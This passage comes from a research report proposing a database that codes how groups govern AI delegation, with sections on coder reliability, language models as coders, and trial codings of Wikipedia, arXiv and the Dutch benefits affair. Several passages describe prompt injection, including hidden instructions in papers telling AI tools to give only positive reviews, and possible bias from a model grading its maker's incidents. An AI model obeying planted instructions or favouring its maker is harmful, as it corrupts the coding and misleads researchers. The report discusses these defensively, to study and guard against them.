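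The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably minimum figures, since few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

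In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of control, because people may not notice that they have lost it.

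A delegation database could borrow the severity scale and the distinction between potential and actual harm. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person or a group over time. Their definition of disempowerment also excludes most losses of skill. They argue that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered, which seems right for a single traveller but less convincing for a group that wants the option to stop delegating. If nobody in a project can test a release by hand any more, its members may be unable to pause the agents even if they understand their situation perfectly.

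### Keeping rules apart from outcomes

A requirement that a person approve every action by an agent belongs among a project's rules, and the share of planted errors that people catch belongs among its outcomes. If coders also treated the requirement as evidence that people had kept control, the database would show that approval rules always preserve control, because the coders had entered the same fact twice. The testers who let 86% of the dangerous commands through were working under such a rule. Similarly, coders would record the power to stop every agent as part of the setting and use an actual attempt to stop them as evidence about the outcome.

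The scheme proposed here also has an overlap, between its question on collective choice and one of its four outcome signs. The question is whether members can propose changes that get an answer, which is close to whether objections change decisions, the outcome sign. Analysts who test the collective-choice principle should leave that sign out and measure the outcome with the other three.

The Arizona State team counted rule-following as an outcome, whereas SESMAD places it between the rules and the final outcome. SESMAD's approach suits AI delegation better, because reviewers can be overwhelmed even if every contributor obeys a limit on open requests.

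### How long a success has lasted

Most of the older commons cases describe a single point in time, so the Arizona State team could not code how long a success had lasted. Agrawal's criticism also raises the question of how long a success must last to count. For irrigation, the answer might be decades. Most of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues tracked are too new to count as lasting successes by any standard.

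Suppose a database contains 40 projects that limit open requests. Ten adopted the limit more than a year ago, and five of those are still in good condition. The other 30 adopted it within the past six months, and all are in good condition so far. An analyst who pooled all 40 would report a success rate of 88%, but only the ten older projects provide evidence of what happens after a year, and their success rate is 50%.

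Coders should record the age of each case at the last observation, and analysts should compare cases at fixed ages, such as 6, 12 and 24 months. If a case is too young for a comparison, coders should record its outcome as "not yet observed" rather than as a success or failure. Some outcomes take longer to appear than others. A backlog can grow in weeks, while people may lose a skill over years.

Analysts should measure longevity by how long the things a setting's members share stay in good condition, using the common identifier to follow the setting across cases. The coding scheme closes a case when the rules change substantially, so measuring how long one set of rules survives would make a group that regularly improves its rules look short-lived. The delegation itself doesn't have to last. When curl's maintainers ended their reward scheme, they showed that they could still close an arrangement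 that had become too much of a burden.

### When outcomes conflict

Cox and colleagues left the outcome blank when an author reported conflicting results. This was cautious, but it removed the cases that could show what a group gives up in exchange for a benefit. Such conflicts may be common, since fewer than a third of the conservation projects that Fariss and colleagues studied benefited both people and the environment. Averaging the results would be no better than leaving a blank, because a large gain and a large loss can cancel out and look like no change.

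An imaginary software project has two hundred contributors and ten reviewers. The contributors send 400 pull requests a month, each taking half an hour to review, and the reviewers have time for 420. The contributors then switch their agents to an automatic approval mode. Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, and this example assumes the same increase.

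| Measure | Six months before the switch | Six months after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Reviewers' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Average satisfaction of all 210 people | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Requests received each month | 400 | 500 |
| Requests waiting at the end | None | 480 |
| Serious faults per 1,000 merged changes | 2 | 2 |
| Sampled changes that an outside expert accepts | 90% | 90% |
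| Attempt to pause the agents | No wish | Tried and failed |

Every month, 80 more requests arrive than the reviewers can handle, so after six months 480 are waiting and a new one will wait about five weeks. The contributors are pleased because their agents save them hours of work. In the fifth month, the maintainers vote to pause all the agents until the backlog is gone. They reverse this two weeks later because the agents have taken over testing new releases and too few people can still do it by hand.

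A survey of everyone in the project would show a clear improvement, because reviewers make up fewer than 5% of respondents. The number of faults and the quality of the code haven't changed. The damage is visible only in the backlog, the reviewers' losses and the failed pause, so each needs its own entry.

The change may have been good overall in its first six months, since two hundred people gained and only ten lost. But the contributors need the reviewers, and if nothing changes, the wait will grow to more than two months by the end of the year. People who use the database may weigh the hours saved against the reviewers' burden differently, depending on their values. If an analyst needs a single verdict, the safest course is to set a minimum for each outcome before looking at the data and to publish all five entries beside the result.

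## Coding the cases reliably

Coders have to turn documents and interviews into these outcomes, and into the answers about rules and settings. If two careful people read the same texts and answer differently, an apparent difference between two cases may only be a difference between two coders. The Arizona State team had this trouble with its 69 commons cases. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons*, the team compares its own work with textbook advice and recommends a better order, which a database of AI delegation could follow in nine steps:

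1. *Screen.* Check that each case passes the five-part test, and put its documents in one folder so that all coders read the same texts.
2. *Draft the codebook.* Write a page of instructions for each question.
3. *Train the coders.* Discuss every question with them and let them practise on cases from outside the sample.
4. *Code a random sample.* Every coder works alone on the same few real cases.
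5. *Test agreement.* Calculate it separately for each question.
6. *Revise.* Rewrite the questions that failed and test them on fresh cases.
7. *Code everything.* Use at least two coders per case and check their agreement along the way.
8. *Test again.* Calculate agreement for the finished database.
9. *Publish.* Release the codebook, the agreement scores and each coder's answers.

The Arizona State team also recommends screening out cases with too little information. This makes sense for a collection of published studies, but in a random sample of groups it would leave only those that write a lot down. When a file has too little information, coders should ask the group for an interview, and if the group refuses, they should keep the case and record what is missing.

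The supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* recommends a ten-part page for each question. Four parts identify the question, and the other six are instructions for answering it. The table below fills in those six for the question about nested layers, on which the Arizona State coders agreed least.

| Part of the page | Entry |
|---|---|
| Full description | If the group is part of a larger body, do the AI rules at each level fit together? |
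| When to use it | The larger body can make AI rules that bind the group. |
| When not to use it | The group belongs to no larger body. Enter "not applicable". |
| Typical example | A software foundation requires people to disclose AI use, and one of its projects adds a limit of three open requests. Enter 1. |
| Less common example | A university allows AI in marking but lets departments be stricter, and one department forbids it. Enter 1. |
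| Close, but doesn't count | The website that hosts a project's code has its own terms on AI. The project is a customer of the website, not a part of it. |

At ten minutes per entry, two coders would need a combined 250 hours or so for a trial round covering the 38 core entries about rules and settings in 20 cases. Later rounds should therefore cover only the revised questions. If ten entries needed revision, a second round on 20 new cases would take the coders about 67 hours combined. They can keep their earlier answers to the questions that passed, but they have to answer the revised questions again for the first 20 cases.

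For the main coding, one pair of coders should answer the questions about rules and another pair should answer those about outcomes, so that knowing the outcome doesn't influence anyone's reading of the rules.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which coders give the same answer. It can mislead when nearly every case gets the same answer, because two coders who paid no attention to the texts would also agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

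α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement researchers observe, and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect if someone shuffled the same answers at random among the cases. Alpha is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse.

Suppose two coders check 20 projects for graduated sanctions. Both answer "present" for 17 projects, and they disagree about the other three. Their agreement is 85%, which the supplement gives as the desirable minimum for a simple percentage. The calculation of alpha has four steps:

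1. The coders disagree on 3 of 20 projects, so Dₒ = 3/20 = 0.15.
2. They have given 40 answers in total, 37 "present" and 3 "absent".
3. If someone draws two of the 40 answers at random, the chance that they differ is Dₑ = (2 × 37 × 3) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.142.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.142, or about −0.05.

The score is so low because every time one coder said sanctions were absent, the other said they were present. If the coders had agreed that nine projects had sanctions and eight did not, and disagreed about three, their agreement would still be 85%, but the expected disagreement would be 0.51 and alpha 0.71.

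Real coders can also agree often and still have a low alpha. One Arizona State team agreed on overall success in two-thirds of its cases, but its alpha was −0.06.

Even careful coders will get a low alpha after a few slips if almost every project has sanctions. The remedy is to add trial cases that probably have the rarer answer and to report percent agreement alongside alpha. Some of the design principles may be rare in AI delegation, as accountable monitors were in the South Indian villages.

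Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha above 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits are conventions, but choosing them in advance stops a team from lowering its standard for a question it likes. The team should drop a question from the core if it still scores below 0.667 after two revisions, and coders can describe the matter in a note instead.

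Alpha can also treat close answers as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. The Arizona State team did not use this option. When a coder answered "4 or 5" on a five-point scale, the team entered it as 45, which counted as a complete disagreement with a colleague's 4. A database of AI delegation should use the version of alpha for ordered answers for all questions answered on a scale, such as the autonomy of agents and the condition of what a group shares.

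### What the Arizona State team found too late

The team used 57 variables and gave nearly every case to three coders. Each coder first worked alone, entering answers and supporting passages in a spreadsheet. The three then met and agreed on group answers, taking any disputes they could not resolve to the project's leaders.

These meetings could correct coding errors. For a fishing village south of Mombasa, three coders had to rate the quality of the fish at the end of the period. One answered 3, another answered 4, and the third answered that the text didn't include this information. The text described a decline in fish stocks but not the quality of the fish, so the group adopted the third coder's answer.

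Before the main coding, the team tested its questions on three cases from the older CPR database and compared its answers with the original ones. The comparison covered only the 45 variables from the CPR project. It left out overall success and the eleven summary entries for the design principles, and the team's later analysis depended on both. The team tested agreement on its main dataset only after it had finished coding, when the coders already suspected that agreement was low.

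The final test covered 60 of the 69 cases, which 13 different teams of three had coded. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* publishes the sum of the 13 alphas for each group of questions. Dividing each sum by 13 gives these averages:

| Group of questions | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| User and resource boundaries | 0.65 |
| Collective choice | 0.62 |
| Monitoring | 0.60 |
| Right to organise | 0.58 |
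| Overall success | 0.57 |
| Graduated sanctions | 0.55 |
| Condition of the resource and equipment | 0.52 |
| Trust, rule-following and equity | 0.51 |
| Local fit and proportional benefits | 0.49 |
| Ways to settle conflicts | 0.49 |
| Nested layers | 0.43 |

The average score over all teams and questions is 0.55, and no group of questions reaches 0.667, so the article is generous in describing many of the scores as only slightly below the usual standard. Local fit and proportional benefits, which Baggio and colleagues call the "linchpin", have some of the lowest scores. But the scores are for individual coders before their meetings. An answer that three people settled on together is probably more reliable, although nobody knows by how much, because no second team coded the same cases.

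Coders could often find evidence of a boundary directly in the text, but they had to infer from scattered remarks whether an organisation was nested. They also had no detailed written description of each variable. The team later wrote a manual with the instruction to look for "any evidence of a degree of modularity or autonomy", but two people could still easily interpret that phrase differently.

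Even the average of 0.43 for nesting overstates agreement, because one team got a perfect score by marking the information as missing every time, in both of its cases. Without that team, the average is about 0.39. Another team agreed perfectly on which of its six cases had succeeded but did worse than chance on nesting, sanctions and ways to settle conflicts, so coders can agree that a village is doing well without agreeing on what its rules are.

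Coders can also drift, gradually changing how they apply a question. When the team reviewed the coders' notes on overall success, it found signs that several coders had considered more than sustainable use and the absence of conflict. This seems to have done little damage, since the coders had disagreed about the verdict in only two of the rechecked cases. Still, agreement among coders is weak evidence against drift, because people who meet regularly may drift together. As a spot check, coders could recode a few cases from the first month without seeing their earlier answers.

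The meetings also had a drawback, because more forceful coders could sway the final answer. The supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* reports that seven coders' own answers matched the group's final answer between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on the coder. One coder won more disagreements than they lost against each of the other six. The team suspects that some people argued more forcefully, but also says that some were better at collecting passages to support their answers, so those who prevailed may have been right more often.

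A database of AI delegation can reduce this risk by storing each coder's first answer before the meeting. At the meeting, coders should compare passages before anyone defends an answer. If they still disagree, a third person who hasn't heard the argument can decide from the passages. With two coders and an occasional third, the core questions for a hundred cases would take a little more than the 1,270 hours estimated earlier. Three coders for every case, as the Arizona State team recommends, would take about 1,900 hours.

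### Absent, unknown or not applicable

Coders will often be unable to answer a question. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had 1,350 fields for its 30 products, and 227 of them (17%) stayed empty. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information. Coding every such gap as a "no" would be a mistake, because a company may do safety work and publish nothing about it.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to read 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and list how companies, courts and others had responded. The model marked 2,803 of the articles "No mitigation taken". Readers could take this label to mean that nobody acted, but the model also had to use it for articles that described no AI incident or didn't mention a response. A company that repaired a fault quietly would look the same in the data as one that did nothing.

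The database should use separate codes for these situations:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | The coder has evidence that the feature is present. | A project blocked a user after two warnings. |
| 0 | The coder has evidence that it is absent. | A maintainer says that nobody checks AI use. |
| No information | The coder searched the listed sources and found no clear answer. | A policy doesn't mention penalties, and nobody agreed to an interview. |
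| Not applicable | The question makes no sense for this case. | A hiring panel has no depletable resource whose limits it could define. |
| Empty | Nobody has answered the question yet. | The coder is waiting for an interview. |

Particular questions keep their existing special answers, such as "no occasion" for a sanction that nobody has needed and "not yet observed" for an outcome in a young case.

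The distinction between 0 and "no information" is the hardest to apply. A feature's omission from a source is evidence that the feature is absent only if the source would have mentioned it had it existed. A repository's complete list of automatic settings would include any automatic limit on open requests, so a coder who finds no limit there can enter 0. A two-paragraph AI policy might well leave out how the project handles disputes, so a coder who finds nothing about disputes there would enter "no information".

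The Arizona State team had separate codes for missing information and for questions that did not apply, but merged them before testing agreement, reasoning that both meant the text held no answer. If one coder thinks a group has no larger body above it and another thinks the documents don't say, they disagree about the group, but merging the codes records this as agreement. A better test would check first whether coders agree that a question has an answer, then whether they give the same answer when both find one. The team with the perfect score for nesting would have passed the first check and had no result for the second.

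Cases with missing details can stay in the database. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the news reports on 112 of 1,331 incidents involving children gave too little detail to classify the harm to the individual child. The researchers left these incidents out of the counts of such harms but used them in their other counts.

### How well people and models code AI cases

The same study gives some idea of how well people can agree about AI cases. After a pilot round on some of the incidents, two researchers coded the rest independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random 150 before they settled their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that most directly caused it. The coders also flagged incidents in which serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed. Their agreement on this flag was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that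 corrects for chance. Given these levels of agreement, the study treats its findings about failures as provisional.

Coders agreed less about why something had happened, or what might have happened, than about what had happened. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a distinction that often depends on someone's intentions. In the codebook for AI delegation, the question about stakes asks for the worst realistic harm, so agreement on it will probably be low in the first trial.

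Worked examples can help with such questions. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. One coder might call this a physical harm and another a loss of liberty. The study files it under autonomy, explaining that the student was not injured and that the main harm was the loss of his freedom. Later coders can apply the same reasoning to similar cases.

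Language models could save much of the coding time, and one test of them looks very encouraging. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to sort the responses to 6,893 incidents into 32 types, such as court action or the removal of a feature. Two people then labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's labels. Kappa was 0.76 between the two people and higher between the model and each person, at 0.84 and 0.88. For the hardest type, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa between the two people was only 0.17.

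The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the people's labels matched each other, but that doesn't prove the model's labels were correct. The model and the people were given only the names of the 32 types, not the definitions, so the test shows that they interpreted the names in similar ways. The people also worked from the model's lists of responses rather than the news articles, so they couldn't notice anything the model had left out.

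Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, compared 375 of the listed responses with the original articles and found 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. This kind of error is serious for AI delegation, because changing "the maintainers say they review every AI-written change" to "the maintainers review every AI-written change" records a promise as a rule in use.

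Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on which of 20 security risks each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.) Precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that belonged there, ranged from 13% to 93%. The models did well on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. They did worst on a narrow class of attacks on the stores of numerical data that some AI systems search, and confused these attacks with neighbouring categories.

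Two of the three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but the scheme's categories would still overlap. A deepfake video of a politician is misinformation, a weapon and an attack through images, and the scheme has a separate category for each. Lambros and Wilson report that their human reviewer found such incidents hard to classify too.

A single reviewer checked 1,200 incidents. The reviewer first labelled each one without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 incidents or more. The votes may have alerted the reviewer to something they had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. With a second reviewer who never saw the votes, the researchers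 could have distinguished between these explanations.

About 38% of the reviewed incidents fit none of the 20 categories. The paper contradicts itself on how the models handled such incidents. In one place it reports that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope, and in another that the classifier never labels an incident out of scope. Anyone who uses a model as a coder should allow it to answer "no information" and "not applicable", and should check that it sometimes does.

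### When a language model can replace a coder

A model should code a question only after people have shown they can agree on the answers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model is right. The model should receive the question's full codebook page and quote a passage for every answer, so that a simple program can check that the passage exists in the saved document. In a random sample of cases, its answers should match those agreed on by two people who coded the cases without seeing its work. It needs to pass this test for rare answers as well as common ones, and again whenever the team changes the model or its instructions.

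Agreement among several models is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases (0.2³), and a majority vote will be wrong in about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, the vote will be wrong in 20% of cases, and every vote will be unanimous. People therefore need to check a random sample of the unanimous answers. Lambros and Wilson do not report how often their reviewer overruled a unanimous vote, which would have been the most useful figure for deciding when to trust one.

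A model's coding may also be biased in favor of the company that made it. GPT-5-mini coded incidents that involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, and one of the 32 types was denial of responsibility. The study did not test whether the model coded OpenAI's incidents more leniently than other companies'. This conflict of interest would be common in a database of AI delegation, because the companies that make the most capable coding agents also make the models best suited to reading the cases.

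A team can easily test for this bias by replacing the names of products and companies with neutral labels, running the model again, and counting how many answers change. It can also have another company's model code the same cases. Suppose a model codes 10% of the cases that use its maker's agents as seriously harmful, and a rival's model codes 20% of the same cases that way. If the two models agree on all other cases, at least one of them is probably biased, and people should code the cases that use those agents themselves.

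Instructions inside the documents can also interfere with the coding. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes an incident in which at least 17 academic papers contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to give only positive reviews. Software projects often openly include instruction files for coding agents, and a model that reads one as evidence might start to follow it. The team should present such files to the model as quoted material and test this set-up on a file containing a harmless instruction, such as to answer every question in French.

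Even with these precautions, models suit some questions better than others. They can search a thousand messages for every mention of a penalty, or find the date a project adopted a rule. People should code the interviews and decide whether a group could really have stopped its agents, at least until a model has passed the test on those questions too.

### A record for every answer

Each answer needs its own record, with the source, the dates and the coder. The imaginary example below covers how a project applies the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, in practice.

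| Field | First coder | Second coder | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and period | Project 14, January to June 2026 | Project 14, January to June 2026 | Project 14, January to June 2026 |
| Question | 5, rule in use | 5, rule in use | 5, rule in use |
| Answer | 1 | No information | 1 |
| Source | Discussion thread, saved copy 31 | AI policy, saved copy 12 | Discussion thread, saved copy 31 |
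| Passage | "Third untested request after two warnings. Blocked for a month." | None | "Third untested request after two warnings. Blocked for a month." |
| Date of source | 14 March 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 14 March 2026 |
| Coder | Coder A | Coder B | Coders A and B |
| Date of coding | 11 January 2027 | 12 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 |
| Codebook version | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The record shows that the coders disagreed because the second coder had looked only at the policy, so the problem was an incomplete search, not an unclear question. If the same thing happened in several cases, the team could add a line to the codebook telling coders to search the discussion threads before entering "no information". The team would not have noticed the problem if it had kept only the agreed answer.

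When a language model codes a case, the coder field should hold the model's exact version and a link to its instructions. For an interview, the source field can hold a number that only the project team can trace to a person. A spreadsheet can store all this, but the Arizona State team warns that coders using one can lose track of passages or type them into the wrong column. It recommends software that lets coders mark a passage in the text and attach their answer to it.

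Lambros and Wilson offer a good model for publishing such records. For each of the 1,200 incidents, they released the reviewer's first label, the models' consensus and the final decision as separate fields, so anyone can recalculate the rates of disagreement. But their records use internal numbers that don't match those in the original incident databases, so readers can't easily look up the full reports. A database of AI delegation should publish the address and date of every public source.

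Many commons studies never reported how well their coders agreed. The Arizona State team names more than ten, including Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*. The team published its own low scores, so other researchers can see which of its variables to treat with caution.

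## Three cases coded as a trial

A proper trial round needs randomly drawn cases and at least two coders, but a few well-documented cases can expose bad questions with less work. The three cases below differ widely. Wikipedia's editors make their own rules for automated editing. Authors who use arXiv, an online archive of research papers, control their own AI tools but depend on the same moderators. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a tax authority scored parents who had no say in how the scoring worked.

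Coding these three cases can test the codebook but not Ostrom's principles. The cases were picked for contrast, and anyone who codes them already knows roughly how they turned out. Even if the case that met the most principles had the best outcome, a different set of three could easily have shown the opposite.

### Wikipedia: bots and AI-written text

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have long used programs called bots to make edits. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot must be harmless, useful and approved, and it must run from its own account. The Bot Approvals Group supervises all bots.

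On 20 March 2026, editors also banned the use of large language models to generate or rewrite article text. The previous guideline had banned only whole new articles written by AI, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still use a model to help with translation, or to suggest corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), editors had agreed that something had to change, but earlier proposals failed because they found the drafts too vague or too rigid. Meanwhile, reports to administrators about AI kept increasing, and an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that editors "were being overwhelmed".

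The ban is harder to enforce than the bot policy, because AI-written text doesn't come from a separate account. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors shouldn't reject text just because it sounds like AI, but should check whether it meets the content policies and look at the writer's other recent changes.

### arXiv: many authors, the same moderators

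Researchers use arXiv to publish papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen every submission. Authors may use AI if they disclose it, and TechSpot reports that every named author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

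arXiv changed its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) describes. In late 2025 it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to find an existing author who would endorse them, and in May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Since 1 October, each submitter may send in only two papers a month. Boboris calls this cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

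The first rule missed most AI-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that review papers contained a higher share of AI-written text, but that the vast majority of AI-written papers were not reviews. The cap may have a similar weakness. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, but Contaldi (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the cap could slow them much. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and about two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors. Only 23.5% of the later papers had an author who appeared on three or more that month, so the cap could have held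 back at most that share.

An AI agent directed by Contaldi collected the data for Contaldi's own paper, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a small proportion of authors who submit many poor papers and use up "a disproportionate fraction of the moderators’ time". Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Dietterich and Contaldi may both be right, because Contaldi counts papers rather than the time moderators spend on them.

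Authors have little formal say in any of this. According to *Board of Directors*, Cornell University and the Simons Foundation, a research funder, appoint eight of arXiv's directors, and those eight may add up to four more. Authors can appeal a rejection. They can expect an answer within two weeks in most cases, but no detailed reasons, according to arXiv's guide, *Appealing a moderation decision*.

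### The Dutch benefits affair: scoring without a say

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit towards parents' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a learning algorithm to score each application's risk of being incorrect, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2020) that the algorithm took into account whether an applicant was Dutch, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

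The Dutch parliament's inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Officials treated parents as fraudsters, and a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake. The affair affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The algorithm did not cause all of this harm. The National Ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) examined 232 families whose benefits were stopped because officials suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The harsh repayment rule came from how officials and courts read the law. The highest administrative court changed its reading in October 2019, so the case ends in that month.

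This case fails the five-part test because the tax authority was the only delegator and the parents delegated nothing. It can enter the database only as a comparison case, like OpenAI's cybersecurity test.

### The codes

The table gives one set of answers, based on public documents without interviews. Each rule has two codes, the first for the written rule and the second for the rule in use. NI means "no information" and NA means "not applicable". The table omits four questions about the setting (speed, dependence on one provider, ease of exit, and the model's measured tendency to misbehave) because the documents contain almost no answers to them.

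| Question | Wikipedia, from 20 March 2026 | arXiv, from 1 October 2026 | Dutch benefits, 2013 to October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | Bots 1 / NI: operators need approval. Text 0 / NI: any editor may use AI for the permitted tasks. | 1 / NI: new authors need an endorsement. | NA: there is one delegator. |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | NI / NI | NI / NI: arXiv names moderators' time but gives no amount. | NA: there is no depletable shared resource. |
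| 2A. Local fit | NI / 1: editors were overwhelmed when they tightened the rule. | 1 / NI: the cap is meant to relieve moderators. | NA |
| 2B. Proportionality | NI / NI | 0 / NI: all submitters have the same cap, and volunteers moderate. | NA |
| 3. Collective choice | 1 / 1: editors debated and approved the ban. | 0 / 0: an appointed board governs, and the cap began on the day of its announcement. | 0 / 0: parents had no say in the scoring. |
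| 4A. Monitoring of use | Bots 1 / NI: the approvals group supervises them. Text NI / NI. | 1 / 1: moderators and a detection program check papers. | NI / NI |
| 4A. Monitoring of the resource | NI / NI | NI / 1: arXiv tracks how many papers it holds back for review. | NA |
| 4B. Accountable monitors | 2 / 2: editors do the monitoring. | 2 / 2: moderators bear the extra work themselves. | 0 / 0: those who checked worked for the authority. |
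| 5. Graduated sanctions | NI / NI | 0 / 1: the announced ban is fixed, but the terms for returning vary. | NI / NI |
| 6. Conflict resolution | NI / NI | 1 / NI: most appeals take up to two weeks. | 1 / 0: parents could object and go to court, but disputes lasted years. |
| 7. Right to organise | 1 / 1: editors set local rules for bots and made the AI rule themselves. | 1 / 1: arXiv is an independent non-profit and set the cap itself. | NA |
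| 8. Nested layers | Bots 1 / NI: bots that work across all wikis must meet local requirements. Text NI / NI. | NA: arXiv belongs to no larger body. | NI / 0: the use of nationality broke privacy law. |
| Values | 1 / NI: a guideline for people | 1 / NI: guidance for authors | NI / NI |
| Autonomy | Bots: up to fully automatic. Text: only suggests. | NI | Only suggests: staff checked high scores. |
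| Reversibility | Within a day: editors can restore an earlier version. | Slowly or at high cost: published papers stay on the record. | Slowly or at high cost: compensation took years. |
| Number of users | NI | NI | One authority |
| Stakes | Damage to rights: a false claim about a living person | Lost time | Damage to rights |
| Legal duties | NI | Authors must disclose significant AI use under arXiv's terms. | NI |
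| Model and version | Unidentified | Unidentified | The authority's own model, version NI |
| Rule-maker | Members | Managers | Managers |
| Common stop | Bots: NI. Text: no, since editors use their own tools. | No: authors use their own tools. | Yes: the authority ran the model. |
| Condition of what the group shares | Start: severe shortage. End: NI. | Start: severe shortage. End: not yet observed. | NA |
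| Harm per exposure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Quality of the work | NI | NI | NI |
| Gains and losses | NI | Authors with more than two papers a month: worse off. Others: not yet observed. | Parents: worse off, with substantial harm. |
| Control: changed or stopped when the group decided | NI | NI | NA |
| Control: speed of the change | NI | NI | NA |
| Control: can work without AI | NI | NI | NI |
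| Control: objections change decisions | NI | NI | NI |

### Where careful coders would disagree

Several Wikipedia rows need two answers because bots and AI-written text have different rules. If each row allows only one answer, one coder might answer for the bots, which have the clearer policy, and another for the text, which is causing the trouble. The codebook should allow a separate set of answers for each delegated task whose rules differ. A second task would add at most 26 entries, which would take each coder more than four hours.

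Coders would also disagree about resource boundaries at arXiv. The question requires a named resource and a quantity, and arXiv has published only the name. One coder might enter 1 for the name, another 0 because arXiv has not specified the amount, and a third "no information" because arXiv may know the amount but not have published it. Two separate questions would solve this, one on whether the group has named the resource and one on whether it knows how much there is.

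arXiv gets a 1 on the local fit question because it considered its moderators when it set the cap. But a group can consider its capacity and still choose a limit that doesn't fit. Contaldi counted 13,536 different authors on September's mathematics papers. If each had submitted two papers of their own, arXiv would have received about 27,000, more than three times the actual number, without anyone exceeding the cap. The revised question should be whether the workload would stay within capacity if everyone used their full allowance. Coders can work this out from the rule and the number of users, so the answer doesn't depend on the outcome.

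A cap that works for the moderators may work badly for authors. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of published science to the time volunteers have, even though AI lets honest researchers get results much faster. The codebook can require coders to list those researchers among the people who lose, but it can't settle whether the cap is worth that loss.

The code for accountable monitors at arXiv depends on whom the coder regards as affected. Moderators suffer when too many papers arrive, and they do the monitoring, so a coder thinking of moderators would enter 2. But an author whose paper they reject can't remove them and gets no detailed explanation, so a coder thinking of authors would probably enter 0. The coder should first list the affected groups and then enter a code for each.

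Sanctions are hard to code because accounts of the same penalty differ. When arXiv announced the ban in May, 404 Media reported that Dietterich described the penalty as a year's suspension, after which every new paper must first pass peer review. In July Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors could ask for reinstatement, and that only some would need to pass peer review first, typically for three papers. One coder might count the suspension and the later condition as two levels, and another as two parts of a single penalty. The instructions should require a different or repeated breach for a second level. By that standard even the 1 for the rule in use is doubtful, because Sigurðsson said only that the condition depends on the reason for the suspension.

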